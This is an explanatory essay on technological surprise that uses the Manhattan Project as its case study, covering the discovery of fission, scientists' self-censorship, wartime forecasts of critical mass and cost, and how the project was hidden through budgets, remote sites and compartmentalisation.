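# Dangerous Technologies That Arrive Without Warning: The Manhattan Project and the Limits of Forecasting

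## What does it mean for a technology to arrive without warning?

A technological surprise is a technology whose existence, timing or use catches some party unprepared. The best documented case is the atomic bomb, which the United States built in secret during the Second World War and dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that the programme behind it, the Manhattan Project, ran at full scale for three years and employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Few people outside the project knew that it existed. Writers on newer technologies, including Ord, return to the case because it seems to show that something enormous can appear suddenly, although how sudden it was depended on what each observer already knew.

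Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Truman Reports, "It is an Atomic Bomb"* (2006) recounts that a White House press officer in Washington released a statement from President Harry Truman at 11 a.m. on 6 August. The bomb had fallen some sixteen hours earlier, but the morning papers had gone to press without the news, and Americans who read them at breakfast knew nothing of any such weapon. By evening they had to take in the bomb, the physics and a government operation that Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* compares in plant, payroll and workforce to the American car industry.

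A worker at Oak Ridge, the closed Tennessee town where the project separated its uranium, already knew about the plant and may have walked through its gates every day for two years. But most people there knew only what their own duties required, according to the popular history site History Hit's *Oak Ridge*. This practice is usually called compartmentalisation. Truman remarked in his statement, reprinted in full in TCC's *Oppenheimer and the Atomic Bomb*, that the workers saw great quantities of material going in and nothing coming out. That day's Knoxville News-Sentinel revealed what the plant was for in the headline "Atomic super-bomb, made at Oak Ridge, strikes Japan", quoted in the blog JFK+50's *U-235 Uranium Produced at Oak Ridge Fueled A-Bomb Dropped on Japan* (2015).

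The bomb was less of a surprise to Soviet intelligence. Klehr and Haynes's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* describes Arthur Adams, a Soviet intelligence officer who lived illegally in the United States and ran a chemist inside the project as his source. The Soviet spy ring heard of the Manhattan Project before the FBI did, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. On 7 August the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told the American ambassador, Averell Harriman, that Americans could keep a secret when they wanted to. The historian Gordin reports in *How Much Did Stalin Know?* that Harriman saw something like a smirk on Molotov's face. Harriman concluded that only the success of the test explosion in New Mexico three weeks before could have surprised Moscow.

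So newspaper readers were surprised that the bomb existed, workers were surprised by its purpose, and officers were surprised, at most, that it worked. Even Truman knew nothing of the project as vice-president; according to the National Park Service, he first heard of it the day after Franklin Roosevelt's death in April 1945. Newspaper readers in Japan learned what the bomb was later than Americans did. On 8 August, their papers reported only "a new type of bomb". *The Soviet Union and the Atomic Bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (Romei, 2020) explains that the interior ministry opposed disclosing what it was.

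### What the plants were making

An atom's small, dense core, the nucleus, consists of protons and neutrons. In fission, a neutron strikes a heavy nucleus and splits it, releasing energy. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in uranium in December 1938, and the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out the basic theory within weeks. By then, as Ord recounts, physicists had been splitting uranium for four years without knowing it. Enrico Fermi's team did so in 1934 but mistook the fragments for new, heavier elements.

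A single fission releases far too little energy to matter outside a laboratory. But it also releases neutrons, which can split more nuclei and release more neutrons in a chain reaction. If each fission causes on average more than one other, the reaction grows exponentially. Ord estimates that a useful release of energy requires multiplying the energy of a single fission by more than 1 followed by twenty zeros. If the number of fissions doubles at every step, 67 steps are enough. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of using a chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone knew of a nuclear process that would drive one.

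Neutrons can also escape through the surface of the uranium before they hit a nucleus, and in a small piece so many escape that the reaction dies out. The critical mass is the smallest amount of fissile material (material that can sustain a chain reaction) that keeps the reaction going under given conditions. Anyone trying to forecast a bomb needed this number, because a weapon that required many tonnes of rare material would have been impractical. When Frisch and his colleague Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, realised how small the critical mass might be, they wrote a secret memorandum to the British government and kept the result out of the journals.

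Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238. Only 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that could fuel a bomb. Isotopes are varieties of one element that differ slightly in weight but are chemically identical, so ordinary chemical processes cannot separate them. Isotope separation took about 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget, and it explains why the Oak Ridge workers saw the plants take in tonnes of ore but keep very little of it.

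Using plutonium avoided the sorting. Plutonium forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor, and chemists can extract it because it is a different element from uranium. The project made its plutonium at Hanford, in Washington State. By Ord's account, the uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and yielded fewer bombs.

A technology's prerequisites are the discoveries, resources and decisions without which it cannot be built. The atomic bomb required all three. Scientists had to discover fission, someone had to obtain uranium ore, and a government had to decide to pay for factories on an unprecedented scale before anyone could guarantee that the bomb would work.

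### Four ways to be caught unprepared

People who say the bomb arrived without warning may mean any of four things, which are easy to confuse because newspaper readers in August 1945 encountered all four on the same day.

People who say a technology arrived without warning may mean that the science was unknown. Truman told the public that before 1939 scientists had believed it was theoretically possible to release atomic energy but knew no practical way to do it. Until Hahn discovered fission, no spy could have stolen the secret, because nobody knew it. This kind of surprise doesn't require anyone to conceal anything. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) gives the example of prions, infectious agents that a researcher described in 1982. The prevailing view held that anything infectious had to carry DNA or RNA, so biologists had not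 known that prions were possible. The discovery eventually forced changes in the handling of food and blood.

Saying that a technology arrived without warning can also mean that the science was known but success seemed distant. From 1939, physicists in several countries understood that a fission bomb might be possible, but they could not tell whether it was years or decades away, and isotope separation seemed industrially impossible to many of them. That judgement was partly due to a lack of persistence. American, British and Soviet engineers all gave up on centrifuges, which separate isotopes by spinning them. After the war, small teams got centrifuges working with existing engineering techniques and found them about fifty times as efficient as the other methods.

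The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, is a purer example of misjudging how far off a technology is. By then the whole world knew that a bomb could be built, and American analysts assumed that Moscow was trying to build one, but secrecy hid the pace of the work and they got the date wrong. Langan Riekhof and Lin put the error at five years or more, which is too high. The CIA document they cite, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, uses 1950 and 1953 as possible dates for a first bomb, and the archivist Burr (2019) accordingly says that the test came one to four years sooner than analysts had expected.

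Concealment can also produce a surprise without any new science. In 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. American officials already knew that the Soviet Union had such missiles, but not that it had shipped some to within range of the continental United States. The Manhattan Project was hidden from most Americans in the same way. Its managers kept its purpose, and as far as they could its existence, secret from outsiders. Knowing more physics would have helped an outsider discover the project a little, but an informant would have helped much more.

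The remaining possibility is that the result lay far off the past trend. Truman put the power of the Hiroshima bomb at more than two thousand times that of the British "Grand Slam", until then the largest bomb ever used in war. A discontinuity is a single advance, on some stated measure, worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. An advance can be a discontinuity whether or not people expect it. The physicists at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory in New Mexico, were working towards such a leap and were not caught unprepared by it. Outsiders could also suspect that one might come, since the New York Times ran an article on the possibility of large fission explosions in April 1939, when the science was still public. A surprise can also occur without a discontinuity, as with the Soviet missiles in Cuba, which were no more powerful than the same missiles at home.

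### The Hoover definition

Langan Riekhof and Lin, writing for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, define a strategic technological surprise as a technological development that unexpectedly overturns core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and so requires a major response. The person surprised must also be a decision maker responsible for policy in the area. This excludes newspaper readers and Oak Ridge workers, however astonished they were.

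The requirement of a major response is awkward, as the two authors partly concede when they grant that policymakers have some discretion over whether a development counts as strategic. If a government barely responds, an event can fall outside the category even though the technology is the same. Anyone who used this definition to measure how often surprises happen would also be measuring how governments react.

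More usefully, they classify surprises across a technology's whole life. The first kind is the emergence of revolutionary science, such as penicillin and prions, and the second is the timing of an innovation, such as the Soviet test. The remaining kinds concern what people do with a technology once it exists. People may find new uses for it, as when hobbyists' camera drones became artillery spotters and grenade carriers in Ukraine. It may spread faster than anyone expected, as smartphones did, whereas the electric light took almost seventy years from Edison's bulb to reach most American households. It may also have late side effects. Asbestos had many industrial uses before doctors linked it to cancer, and the printing press spread across Europe for about fifty years before it began to disrupt the established powers. Finally, effects can compound, so that a technology matters only once others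 are in place. The internet began as a way to connect mainframe computers and reached ordinary people only through cheap personal computers and then smartphones.

These categories sort surprises by when they happen, not by why the observer missed them, and secrecy is not a separate category. Langan Riekhof and Lin treat deception as one of several conditions that contribute to surprise. They also think that surprise at the emergence of a technology has become less likely because research is now conducted so openly. The Hoover Institution's summary of their paper goes further, saying that strategic surprises "rarely come without warning".

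Their main example is R1, a model that the Chinese artificial intelligence company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It shocked American policymakers, who had assumed that China could not produce competitive systems at scale. Most AI researchers were not shocked, since Chinese papers, patents and commercial activity had shown the progress for months. The case shows that a government can be surprised even when the evidence is public, but it supports the general claim less well. A warning sign is an observation, available before a technology appears, that is more likely if the technology is coming than if it is not. Apparent warning signs are easy to find in hindsight. To judge how useful the Chinese papers were as a warning, one would want to know how often equally promising papers led nowhere. Nor can one use a case in which everything was published to estimate how much warning to expect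 when important results are kept unpublished.

### Three terms from forecasting

Trend extrapolation predicts a quantity by assuming it will keep changing as it has in the past. It works as long as the causes of the trend stay the same. A forecaster who plotted the largest bomb of each year up to 1944 and extended the line would have underestimated the power of the Hiroshima bomb by a factor of about two thousand, because the history of chemical explosives gave no information about uranium.

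A base rate is how often something happens in a defined class of cases, and it can depend heavily on the definition. Ord notes that all five major powers in the war attempted an atomic bomb. Only the United States had one before the war ended, which gives a rate of one in five. But Britain had by then joined forces with the Americans, so one could equally count four attempts and one success, or five attempts and two successes. With so few cases, the rate ranges from 20 to 40 per cent depending on how they are counted.

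Forecasters are well calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that about one in ten of the events they give a 10 per cent chance occurs. Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together, so a single surprise seldom shows whether a forecaster was any good. Hindsight makes this hard to accept. The Department of Defense's *The Uncertain Summer of 1945* warns researchers against looking at the bomb "through post-Hiroshima eyes", since no one was sure before 6 August that it would work in a military setting. A physicist who in 1939 gave a wartime bomb a one in ten chance would have looked foolish six years later, but might still have been perfectly calibrated.

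## Could the atomic bomb be foreseen before the work became secret?

A physicist who gave a wartime bomb a one in ten chance in 1939 could have based that forecast on published evidence. Two years earlier it would have been little more than a guess, because fission had not been discovered. For a while after the discovery, physicists published almost everything they learned about uranium in ordinary journals.

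### An idea without a mechanism

Scientists had speculated about the energy inside atoms since the start of the century. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, follow the discussion through four decades and find plenty of confidence on both sides but little about how anyone might release the energy. Such forecasts gave observers no specific development to watch for. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that the release was inevitable, perhaps soon and perhaps after a century. Two years later the British biochemist J. B. S. Haldane expected people to reach the moon first.

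Leo Szilard had a more specific idea in 1933. He had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), in which atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities, and Ernest Rutherford's public dismissal of atomic power that September bothered him. He reasoned that a chain reaction needed an element that absorbed one neutron and gave off two, but he didn't know which one would. He filed patent applications from the spring of 1934, wrongly believing that beryllium would work. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* quotes his warning to the British government about "explosive bodies" many thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs. The patent could stay secret only if a government office held it, so Szilard gave it to the Admiralty in 1936.

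The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which summarises Katja Grace's study of Szilard for the institute, calls it unclear whether he meant the patent to hide the idea or to bring it to the military's attention, and concludes that it did neither. His letters from those years suggest that he wanted to hide it. In 1935 he proposed to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that nuclear physicists in England, America and one or two other countries should share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction was unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind, and they suspected that he wanted the patents for money.

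The Soviet physicist Lev Landau had the same idea in 1934. He remarked that if somebody found a reaction that was triggered by neutrons and released more of them, "one is all set". That year the German chemist Ida Noddack suggested in print that uranium nuclei might be breaking into large pieces. According to Ord, she offered no proof and the paper had little influence. It was so little known that Badash and colleagues, reviewing the pre-war discussion half a century later, thought it had included no speculation about splitting heavy elements.

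By the end of 1934, scientists had thought of both halves of the bomb's physics, but nobody had put them together. It is hard to blame anyone for this, since readers of Noddack's paper had no way to tell her guess from the wrong ones, and Szilard and Landau hadn't published their ideas. Even Szilard lost faith after his hopes for another element, indium, also failed, and in the last days of 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty asking to withdraw his patent. Hahn had discovered fission that same month. When the news reached Szilard in January, he cabled London to disregard the letter.

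### From fission to chain reaction in a week

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission through chemistry. They had bombarded uranium with neutrons and were separating out what they took to be radium, which is close to uranium in weight, but it behaved like barium, an element from the middle of the periodic table. They trusted the chemistry but acknowledged in their paper that a series of coincidences might have misled them. Meitner and Frisch then pictured the nucleus as a drop of liquid that a neutron could stretch until it split in two. They calculated that each split released about 200 million electron volts, compared with only a few for the most energetic chemical reactions.

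Frisch confirmed this by experiment on 13 January 1939. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who exclaimed "Oh, what fools we have been!" when Frisch told him, carried the news to the United States, where it slipped out at a Princeton meeting on 16 January. Ten days later, Bohr and Enrico Fermi announced it at a conference in Washington.

After fission was discovered, most physicists who thought about its applications saw almost at once that a chain reaction might be possible. Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California each did so within about a week, by Ord's account, although only two people had in the previous six years. Oppenheimer first "proved" that fission was impossible. A few hours later, after seeing the pulses on an oscilloscope, he suggested that fission should release neutrons, and he was soon talking about bombs.

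Frisch himself at first missed the possibility of a chain reaction. When Christian Møller, a colleague in Copenhagen, suggested one to him, he replied in effect that uranium ore lies in the ground without exploding, so fission must release too few neutrons. This is a good argument about ordinary uranium, in which uranium-238 absorbs too many of the neutrons, but it fails for pure uranium-235, as Frisch realised a year later.

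Once physicists knew about fission, they quickly and easily inferred that a chain reaction might be possible. Before then, even Leo Szilard, who had conceived of the chain reaction, didn't know which element could sustain one. An outsider could therefore hardly have warned of the bomb before fission became known in January 1939.

### Why Paris published

Szilard, by then in New York, asked Fermi to keep quiet about fission. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard later explained that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down a possibility he considered remote, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

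On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie that fission might release neutrons, and that a chain reaction might then lead to bombs that would be especially dangerous in the hands of certain governments. He said he would send a cable if physicists in New York agreed to withhold their results. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris, mentioning his own work on fission but not secrecy. After weeks without a cable, Joliot-Curie and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski decided that the Americans had probably dropped the idea. In mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons (Weart dates the note to 16 March, Ord to the 18th).

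Fermi and Szilard had just found the same thing at Columbia University. Their group sent its papers to the *Physical Review*, America's main physics journal, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed for secrecy. Fermi disliked the idea but accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal to delay publication.

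At the end of March, Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré in Szilard's circle, cabled Halban a complete plan. Authors would send their papers to the journals as usual, to establish who had found what first, but editors would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists promised support. Bohr agreed too, though he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

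The French refused, and Weart reconstructs their reasons from papers and later interviews. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists. He and his colleagues needed to publish first to raise money for nuclear power, which seemed to them much closer than a weapon. They couldn't believe that every laboratory would honour a pact that, so far as they knew, came from two refugees loosely attached to the Columbia group. They also expected manuscripts passed around four countries to reach Germany and the Soviet Union. Finally, they thought the secret was already out, because a news release from the agency Science Service had wrongly credited a Washington laboratory with their discovery. The Washington group had seen only a few late neutrons, a harmless side effect.

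*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's official history of the bomb, attributes the refusal to a single letter sent to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement. This explanation fits the Washington episode, but it leaves out the reasons the French would have been reluctant anyway.

On 22 April *Nature* printed a second French note, which estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, so the note made a chain reaction look easier than it was. In Britain the physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany two groups of scientists independently wrote to ministries, and on 29 April officials held a secret meeting on fission. The New York Times article on large fission explosions appeared the same day.

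Newspapers had carried the story for months. On 28 January the Washington *Evening Star* ran the front-page headline "Power of New Atomic Blast Greatest Achieved on Earth", though its reporter added that fission had no present significance as a source of power. On 24 February a Science Service release mentioned an explosive chain reaction in its headline and quoted Fermi as saying that the possibility was certainly there. *Science News Letter* reprinted the agency's report on the French neutrons on 1 April. By the end of April, a careful newspaper reader could have learned that physicists considered the bomb a serious possibility, but could not have told from the articles how soon it might be built.

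Weart thinks Szilard's scheme came very close to succeeding. That seems generous, because Germans had discovered fission, they had good nuclear physicists, and counting neutrons was the obvious next experiment. Joliot-Curie's agreement would probably have kept a few ministries ignorant for some months longer, which might have been useful in 1939.

### How American journals fell silent

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. When Szilard asked the government's new uranium committee for help, an admiral at its April 1940 meeting suggested that the scientists censor themselves as they thought necessary.

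The physicists withheld their results one paper at a time. In February 1940 Szilard sent the *Physical Review* a long calculation showing that a nuclear reactor could probably work, and asked the journal not to print it yet. Fermi and Herbert Anderson then found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that graphite, a form of carbon, could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the measurement, but George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, eventually sided with Szilard.

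In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a draft article on getting atomic energy from uranium-238. Turner thought it was wild speculation, but it in effect described how to make plutonium, which nobody had yet discovered. Szilard persuaded him to delay publishing it.

On 15 June 1940, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson in Berkeley, who had made neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. They hadn't seen the connection with bombs. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had already proposed a committee to vet papers before publication. Smyth dates the proposal to April, and Weart to around the start of June. Editors sent Breit papers they were unsure about, he circulated them to colleagues, and the committee told the journals which to hold. The scheme was voluntary and soon covered every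 field of possible military interest. When Glenn Seaborg's team discovered plutonium, its letters to the *Physical Review* went unpublished until after the war, as a book review in *Inference* (2021) notes.

The secrecy was itself a warning sign. *Time* reported that atom-smashing research in California had become secret and that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice. According to Ord, Soviet scientists noticed that well-known physicists and chemists had stopped publishing in the journals and concluded that America was working on a bomb.

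The effect of the censorship is harder to judge. German scientists measured carbon wrongly, rejected it as a moderator, and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart therefore suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might have changed the course of the war. But Soviet physicists had measured carbon correctly and, according to Ord, published the result in the *Physical Review* in 1940, where the Germans seem not to have noticed it. The Soviets overlooked the neptunium letter for three years, until their spies told them about plutonium. MIRI reasonably concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation but may have made little difference, because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

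### A pound or many tons

The journals did not settle how much uranium a bomb would need. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, an associate of Joliot-Curie, published an estimate that the critical mass was 44 tons for a bare sphere, or 13 tons if a surrounding shell reflected escaping neutrons back inside. It is doubtful that this figure was for uranium-235, as Ord describes it, since Weart reports that physicists at the time imagined a bomb as tons of natural uranium and that nobody had seriously considered isolating much uranium-235. Perrin's estimate may have been reasonable for natural uranium.

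Early in 1940, when Frisch and Rudolf Peierls were both in Britain, Frisch asked what would happen in a lump of pure uranium-235. Peierls already had the mathematics. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, he had published a theory of critical mass in the autumn of 1939 but had not put any numbers into it, because physicists knew the relevant constants only roughly.

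Frisch and Peierls (1940) sent the government a short calculation in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*. They first estimated the average distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus, which depends on how closely the nuclei are packed and how large a target each one presents. Assuming a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre and a target area, or cross-section, of 10⁻²³ square centimetres, they got 2.6 centimetres. If each fission released 2.3 neutrons, a sphere would become critical at a radius of 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres, and a mass of about 600 grams.

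Nobody had measured the cross-section for fast neutrons on uranium-235, so Frisch and Peierls argued from theory that almost every collision would cause fission. Their estimate of the critical mass was very sensitive to this assumption. Halving the cross-section doubles the distance a neutron travels, and so doubles the critical radius. Because mass grows with the cube of the radius, the critical mass becomes eight times larger. A cross-section two and a half times smaller would have given roughly 10 kilograms. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) finds their estimate far too low but their analysis fundamentally sound.

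The memorandum also explained why the neutrons had to be fast. A neutron takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to slow down and hit a nucleus. By then, the heat would have burst the bomb and stopped the reaction, with no more effect than ordinary explosives. With fast neutrons, each step of the chain reaction takes only a few billionths of a second. American researchers overlooked this for two years, until the British told them.

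Frisch and Peierls were hopeful about the factory. They proposed 100,000 tubes that would separate isotopes by heat and yield 100 grams of uranium-235 a day, at a cost they called "certainly not prohibitive". The Americans later found that this method couldn't enrich uranium to weapons grade. Frisch and Peierls also told the government that a German plant could be too small to attract attention, so they listed other warning signs, such as German purchases of uranium and the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, the Munich chemist who had invented the method.

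Britain set up the MAUD Committee in response. Its members said they began with more scepticism than belief, but in July 1941 they reported that a bomb was practicable and that the material for the first one could be ready by the end of 1943, provided no major unforeseen difficulty arose (MAUD Committee, 1941). They chose gaseous diffusion, which forces a uranium gas through very fine mesh. The American plants later relied mainly on this method.

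The table compares these estimates with the outcomes that Ord collected. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of uranium, of which about 51 kilograms (80 per cent) was uranium-235.

| Source of estimate | Quantity | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perrin, May 1939 | Critical mass | 44 tons bare, 13 tons with reflector | Less than half of what the Hiroshima bomb contained |
| Frisch and Peierls, early 1940 | Critical mass | "A pound or two" (600 g in the memorandum) | The same |
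| MAUD, July 1941 | Uranium-235 per bomb | 10 kg | About 51 kg, in 64 kg of enriched uranium |
| MAUD | Explosive energy | 3.6 kilotons | About 13 kilotons |
| MAUD | Separation plant | $20 million | At least $870 million |
| MAUD | Running cost per bomb | $1.4 million | About $97 million |
| MAUD | First bomb's material ready | End of 1943 | Mid-1945 |

Sources disagree about the Hiroshima yield. Ord's table of the bombings gives about 13 kilotons, his comparison with a later hydrogen bomb implies a little over 14, and Truman announced more than 20. MAUD's prediction was therefore too low by a factor of four to six, mostly because the real bomb contained more uranium. Its prediction of the energy per kilogram was close. MAUD's own summary gives a destructive effect equal to 1,800 tons of TNT, half of Ord's figure for the prediction, perhaps because it measures damage instead of energy.

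### Why the bomb could look impossible or cheap

The cost of a bomb's material is the mass required multiplied by the cost of separating each kilogram, so errors in the two numbers multiply. MAUD's running cost was $1.4 million for 10 kilograms, or $140,000 a kilogram. Ord's figure is $97 million for about 51 kilograms, or $1.9 million a kilogram. The committee therefore underestimated the mass by a factor of five and the cost per kilogram by a factor of nearly fourteen, which made its estimate about seventy times too low. Neither error alone would be shocking for an industry that didn't yet exist.

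MAUD's estimate for the plant was no more accurate. The committee expected a plant costing £5 million, or $20 million, to produce a kilogram of uranium-235 a day. By the end of the war, the American plants had cost more than forty times as much and were producing slightly less, about 0.8 kilograms a day, or enough for one bomb every two months.

Suppose a physicist in 1940 had known the true cost of separating uranium-235 and was unsure only about how much a bomb needed. At $1.9 million a kilogram, the memorandum's 600 grams would have cost just over $1 million. Thirteen tons would have cost about $25 billion, and 44 tons about $84 billion, more than a quarter of everything the United States spent on the war. The wartime plants would have needed over forty years to make even 13 tons. Competent people could therefore do the multiplication correctly and conclude that the bomb was either impossible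 or cheap, depending on whether they started from tons or a pound.

Bohr belonged to the first camp. He had suggested that the rare isotope was the one that slow neutrons split, so he understood what a bomb would require. In 1939 he said it could never be done "unless you turn the United States into one huge factory". When he later saw the scale of the Manhattan Project, he joked that he had been right. He was right that it would take an enormous industry, but he had underestimated the size of the country. At its peak, the project used only 0.4 per cent of US output and 0.2 per cent of the workforce.

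Frisch and Peierls made the opposite error. They underestimated the critical mass, which may have helped get the work started. They acknowledged that the technical difficulties would grow if the critical mass were appreciably larger than a pound. The plant they imagined would have produced enough uranium-235 for a one-kilogram bomb in ten days, but it would have needed about seventeen months to produce the amount in the Hiroshima bomb. If they had known this, and what each kilogram would cost, their memorandum would have made a much weaker case for starting.

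### What the journals left out

Physicists published fission research openly for about seventeen months in America, from January 1939 to June 1940, and for about eight months in Britain, France and Germany. During that time anyone could read that uranium-235 was the isotope needed and that each fission released two or three neutrons. By January 1940 nearly a hundred papers on fission had appeared. Frisch and Peierls wrote that all the theoretical data relevant to their problem were in print, and the MAUD Committee thought that its approach would occur to any capable physicist.

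But few people were capable physicists in this sense, and most of them missed something. The Americans overlooked fast neutrons, the Germans misjudged carbon as a moderator, and the French were thinking about power stations. A general or a minister had to rely on whichever physicist he asked, and in 1939 one future member of the Manhattan Project could have told him a bomb was possible while another told him it was not.

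Before the bombing of Hiroshima, the public had no usable figure for the critical mass and did not know how much it cost to separate isotopes or that plutonium offered a cheaper route to a bomb. No one knew the cost of separation until the American plants were running. The MAUD Committee had studied separation in great detail but still badly misjudged its cost, and it set plutonium aside to concentrate on uranium-235.

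Scientific journals also could not show how much a government would spend on a bomb. After Szilard and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt in 1939, he set up a committee whose first grant, in February 1940, was $6,000. By November 1941, Smyth reports, Washington had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000 in total, while a single wartime laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million. An observer who knew all the physics and could also see these accounts would have had good reason to expect no bomb before the war ended. Washington decided to enlarge the programme that December.

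## How was the Manhattan Project hidden, and who found out?

US government spending on the bomb rose more than a hundredfold after the programme was enlarged. Ord reports that the government spent about $15 million in the three years up to September 1942, when the army engineer Leslie Groves took charge, and $1.8 billion in the three years after that. Withholding physics papers had required the cooperation of some scientists and a few editors, but to hide factories on this scale the government also had to deal with congressmen, newspapers, construction workers and people living nearby.

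### Nine days of war spending

From the discovery of fission to the end of August 1945, the American programme cost $1.83 billion. Just over half of this was spent in 1944, when the programme cost about 0.4 per cent of American GDP. The 1944 spending would have been hard to miss in peacetime, because it equalled roughly a tenth of the entire federal government's spending in 1939, which was about $9 billion.

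But the United States spent $296 billion on the Second World War, 162 times the cost of the bomb. An auditor with the complete war accounts would have been looking for six dollars in every thousand, or nine days of spending at the average rate. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives nearly the same proportion in 1996 dollars, $20 billion out of about $3.3 trillion. Clothing cost almost three times as much as the bomb, and the B-29 bomber, which eventually carried it, cost about $3 billion according to the Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*.

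The war also provided ordinary explanations for the project's secret sites. In 1943 the army was building camps, arsenals and laboratories all over the country and kept quiet about many of them, so one more fenced town with armed guards was weak evidence of anything unusual.

The project was easier to see on other measures. The Veterans Breakfast Club cites an estimate that it consumed more than half of the army's construction labour and steel in 1943. If that is roughly right, an official who allocated steel was much more likely to notice the project than one who read budgets.

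Contractors employed a little over 125,000 people at the peak in June 1944, not counting several thousand military personnel, and turnover was high. Assuming that about 17 per cent left each month, the historian Alex Wellerstein estimates on his blog Restricted Data that some 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by August 1945. The National Park Service's *Leaders of the Manhattan Project* gives more than 500,000 over five years, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Spotlight* mentions estimates above 600,000. Ord puts the labour at about 220,000 person-years, or little more than five months for each of half a million people. Most of the people who had worked on the project had therefore left before the war ended, and were free to talk about what they had seen.

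### Keeping Congress out

Congress normally approves federal spending, so a secret project needed another source of money. The engineer Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, told President Roosevelt in December 1942 that it would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" to defend the project before an appropriations committee. According to *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013), the early money came from special funds that Roosevelt could spend as he chose. Officials later told a small group of politicians about the project so that they could approve further requests and silence their colleagues.

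Other members of Congress noticed that something was absorbing scarce resources, but officials sent them away. Representative Albert Engel of Michigan threatened to raise the matter on the floor of the House unless someone explained it to him, but eventually relented. Senator Harry Truman also asked and learned nothing official about the bomb's purpose. Groves and the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, gave him his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, less than two weeks after he became president and less than fifteen weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima.

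Without the usual hearings, the project did not have to tell outsiders how quickly its cost was growing. In a memoir quoted in Isegoria's *It was much less than our total over-all spending* (2025), Groves recalls understanding in September 1942 that the job would cost less than $100 million. He was then supervising all army construction, and his department spent more than that in a normal week. Three months later, in a letter to Roosevelt, Bush guessed $400 million, which he called "a serious figure". The final cost was about five times that, so even a spy who had copied the letter would have greatly underestimated the size of the project.

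### Fences, cover names and compartments

Groves put the largest plants and the weapons laboratory far from big cities. About 1,200 residents had to leave the Hanford site, and Los Alamos took over the grounds of a boys' boarding school in the New Mexico mountains. The project also used deliberately dull names. "Manhattan District" sounded like any other regional office of the Army Corps of Engineers, and the reactor physicists in Chicago worked at a "Metallurgical Laboratory".

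The sites were remote, but people nearby still knew they existed. Thousands of construction workers from the surrounding area had worked at Los Alamos, and its staff shopped in Santa Fe. The school's former director told the army that everyone in Santa Fe knew there was some scientific project up there, but that people lost interest after months without learning more. Los Alamos staff also tried to spread a rumour in Santa Fe that they were building an electric rocket. When the test explosion lit up the desert in July 1945, the army announced that an ammunition store had blown up.

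Compartmentalisation protected the project's purpose, which mattered most. When Bill Wilcox asked at his job interview what he would be working on at Oak Ridge, he was told, "No, can't tell you. Secret! Secret, secret, secret!" The physicist Henry Smyth, who ran two divisions, joked that the rules forbade him to talk to himself. Compartmentalisation also made some orders look idiotic to the people carrying them out. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* of Groves's memoir describes how Groves ordered airmen to fly two ordinary-sized boxes across the Pacific in two large cargo planes when planes were scarce. One box held uranium-235. The second plane was there so that someone would know where to look if the first went down, but nobody could tell the crews this.

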